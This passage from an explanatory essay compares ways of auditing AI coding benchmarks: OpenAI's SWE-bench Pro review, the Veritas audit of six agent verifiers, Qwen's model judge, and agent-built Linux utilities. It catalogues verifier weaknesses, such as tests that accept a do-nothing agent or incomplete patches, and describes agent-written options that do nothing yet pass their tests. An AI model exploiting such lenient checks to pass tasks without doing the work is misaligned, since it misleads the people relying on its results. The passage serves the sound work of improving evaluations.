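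OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis.

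| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |
| Tasks whose tests check too little | 4.1% of 731 | 9.4% of 731 |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the two totals. Both totals are based on the assumption that the other 445 tasks are sound. OpenAI does not mention checking a random sample of those tasks in its account, although even a small sample would have tested that assumption.

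The most common faults were tests that demand a particular implementation, descriptions that leave out requirements, tests that check too little, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. Of these, only the tests that check too little clearly let wrong patches through. They were the main fault in about 15% of the tasks that the agents' review judged broken and about 28% of the tasks that the engineers judged broken. Most of the faults therefore make the benchmark too strict.

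Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the reference or benefited from weak tests.

### Veritas's audit of six benchmarks

*Veritas* found the opposite pattern in the official verifiers of six benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers mostly started from a correct solution and altered it to make test examples. A verifier should accept the original and any harmless variation, and reject an attempt that does nothing or leaves out a necessary step. The researchers found every fault in the table by running such an example through the real verifier.

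| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong output or reject a right one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a near miss, and on 24 more the database comparison accepts an agent that did nothing |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
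| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 6 accept a damaged output |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 accept a damaged output |

In Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the suspected faults that remained after review made the verifier too lenient, and 29 made it too strict. One verifier compares five totals for processed transactions but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

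MCP-Atlas is an exception. Its judge is a language model told to accept numbers within 5% of the right value. The judge wrongly rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and wrongly accepted numbers that were 6% off on only 40.

The OpenAI and Veritas results differ partly because the auditors looked for faults in different ways. In its first audit, OpenAI started from tasks that models had failed, and its filter for SWE-bench Pro used records of failed attempts. A test that wrongly accepts a patch doesn't produce a failure to investigate. Most of Veritas's altered solutions were wrong, and a wrong solution can only reveal that a verifier is too lenient. *SWE-ABS*, which started from patches that had passed, found many wrong ones on SWE-bench Pro too. The same benchmark can therefore be both too strict and too lenient, and each method finds mainly one kind of fault.

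The benchmarks also differ in where their tests came from. SWE-bench's tests come from pull requests and often require details of one particular fix. DeepSWE's tests are meant to accept any implementation that works. That should reduce wrongful rejections, but it may make incomplete patches easier to miss.

The result of auditing a set of tests also depends on the kind of nearly correct patch used. When the Veritas researchers removed one line from reference patches for 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the official tests rejected every altered patch. The tests looked reliable by that measure, but *SWE-ABS* and earlier studies found many wrong patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. A patch with a missing line usually fails to fix the reported problem, whereas a model's wrong patch often fixes it and breaks something else.

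### Models as auditors

Because human review is slow, both OpenAI and the Veritas researchers used models to find suspected faults. For Agents' Last Exam, a model read about 43,000 lines of verifier code and reported 723 faults. A second model tried to refute each report, with any doubt counting against it, and 158 survived. Of the rejected reports that cited real code, 83% described intended behaviour or exaggerated a problem, and 4% relied on invented numbers or misread code.

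The researchers then ran examples for 70 of the reported faults. The examples confirmed 36 faults and refuted 2. One example failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks. A suspected fault is therefore much easier to trust when it comes with an example that can be run than when it rests on a model's opinion alone.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team uses a model to judge whether the instructions and tests of its GitHub tasks match. The model can open files and run commands, and it decides by majority vote. The team compares its verdicts with human labels using precision, recall and F1, which combines the first two. The paper doesn't say which verdict counts as positive, but judging by the measure's name, it is probably "the tests match the instructions". If so, precision is the share of approved tasks whose tests really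 match, and recall is the share of matching tasks that the model approves.

| Version of the judge (Qwen-Max, three votes) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 73.5% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| With examples | 78.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| With examples and the reference patch | 75.9% | 87.2% | 81.2% |

The version with the reference patch has the highest F1, but it also approves more tasks with mismatched tests. The percentages are consistent with this judge approving 41 of 47 matching tasks and 13 mismatched ones, compared with 37 and 10 without the patch. Seeing the patch may make a test look reasonable because the test fits the patch, even when the instructions never asked for that behaviour. About a quarter of the tasks approved with the patch still have mismatched tests, so the judge can help filter tasks, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the tests match.

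The filter still helped in training. A Qwen model trained on the filtered tasks did better on two of three versions of SWE-bench and about as well on the third. The team also found more faulty tasks among those its model never solved, which supports OpenAI's decision to look for unfair tests in such tasks.

### A version of "make" that passed more than 20 audits

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) found that model audits can miss large gaps in a program. In the study, Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, rebuilt ten Linux utilities from their manuals. One agent turned each manual into a checklist and tests, and others designed and wrote the program. An agent with no memory of the coding work then audited the program against the manual. If the auditor found a fault, the coding agent repaired it and the program went through another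 audit.

One of the utilities was `make`, which follows a project's instructions to build software from source code. The new version passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 audit rounds, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers then used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL, SQLite and FFmpeg. These builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

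The code, tests and audits all relied on an agent's reading of the same manual, so a feature missing from that reading could be missing from all three. People who had used the original `make` for years wrote the kernel's build instructions, so building the kernel tested combinations of features that the agents hadn't thought of.

In `less`, a program for reading text files, the agents had left eleven options that did nothing. The program recognised and stored each option but never used it. These faults went undetected through four audit rounds and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, much like checking that a report contains a citation without checking that the citation supports the claim.

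Repeated audits still caught many smaller faults, and some corrected mistakes from earlier audits. One auditor wrongly concluded that `grep`, a text-search program, should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines. The coding agent made the change, then reversed it after the next auditor found in the manual that a negative number means no limit.

The finished programs did well on fuzz testing, which runs a program on large numbers of random or mutated inputs and looks for crashes and hangs. It found 5 failures in the AI-written versions and 19 in the original human-written ones. But a missing feature can also prevent a crash. The original version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, crashed in a library when handling certain international characters. The AI version avoided the crash but silently discarded accented letters and other non-ASCII characters at its prompt. That behavior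 would pass fuzz testing, even though users could not enter accented file names correctly.

### Choosing among people, models and realistic use

| Auditor | Cost in these studies | Often catches | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At least 828 reviews for 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 1,430 for 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks | Unfair requirements and tests that check too little | Faults that several reviewers overlook for the same reason |
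| Models | Computing time, plus people to check the findings | Local faults in code, and contradictions between tests and instructions | Features missing from their own reading of the task |
| Realistic use | About a week to find and repair the gaps in `make` | Missing features that real projects need | Errors that cause no visible failure, and features nobody uses |

For SWE-bench Pro, people identified more than twice as many tasks with weak tests as the agents did. This supports using people to audit a random sample of accepted outputs, where the auditor needs to notice what a test leaves out. Their verdicts still need checking, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Models can search far more material than people, so they are better suited to proposing faults that somebody then confirms by running an example.

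Realistic use tests a program against the requirements of people who did not help write it or its tests. This worked well for `make` because a failed build is hard to overlook. But the shop's faulty join would return a plausible total, and people could use it for months without noticing the error. Somebody would have to compare the total with a separate record, such as the payments in the shop's bank account, to find the error.
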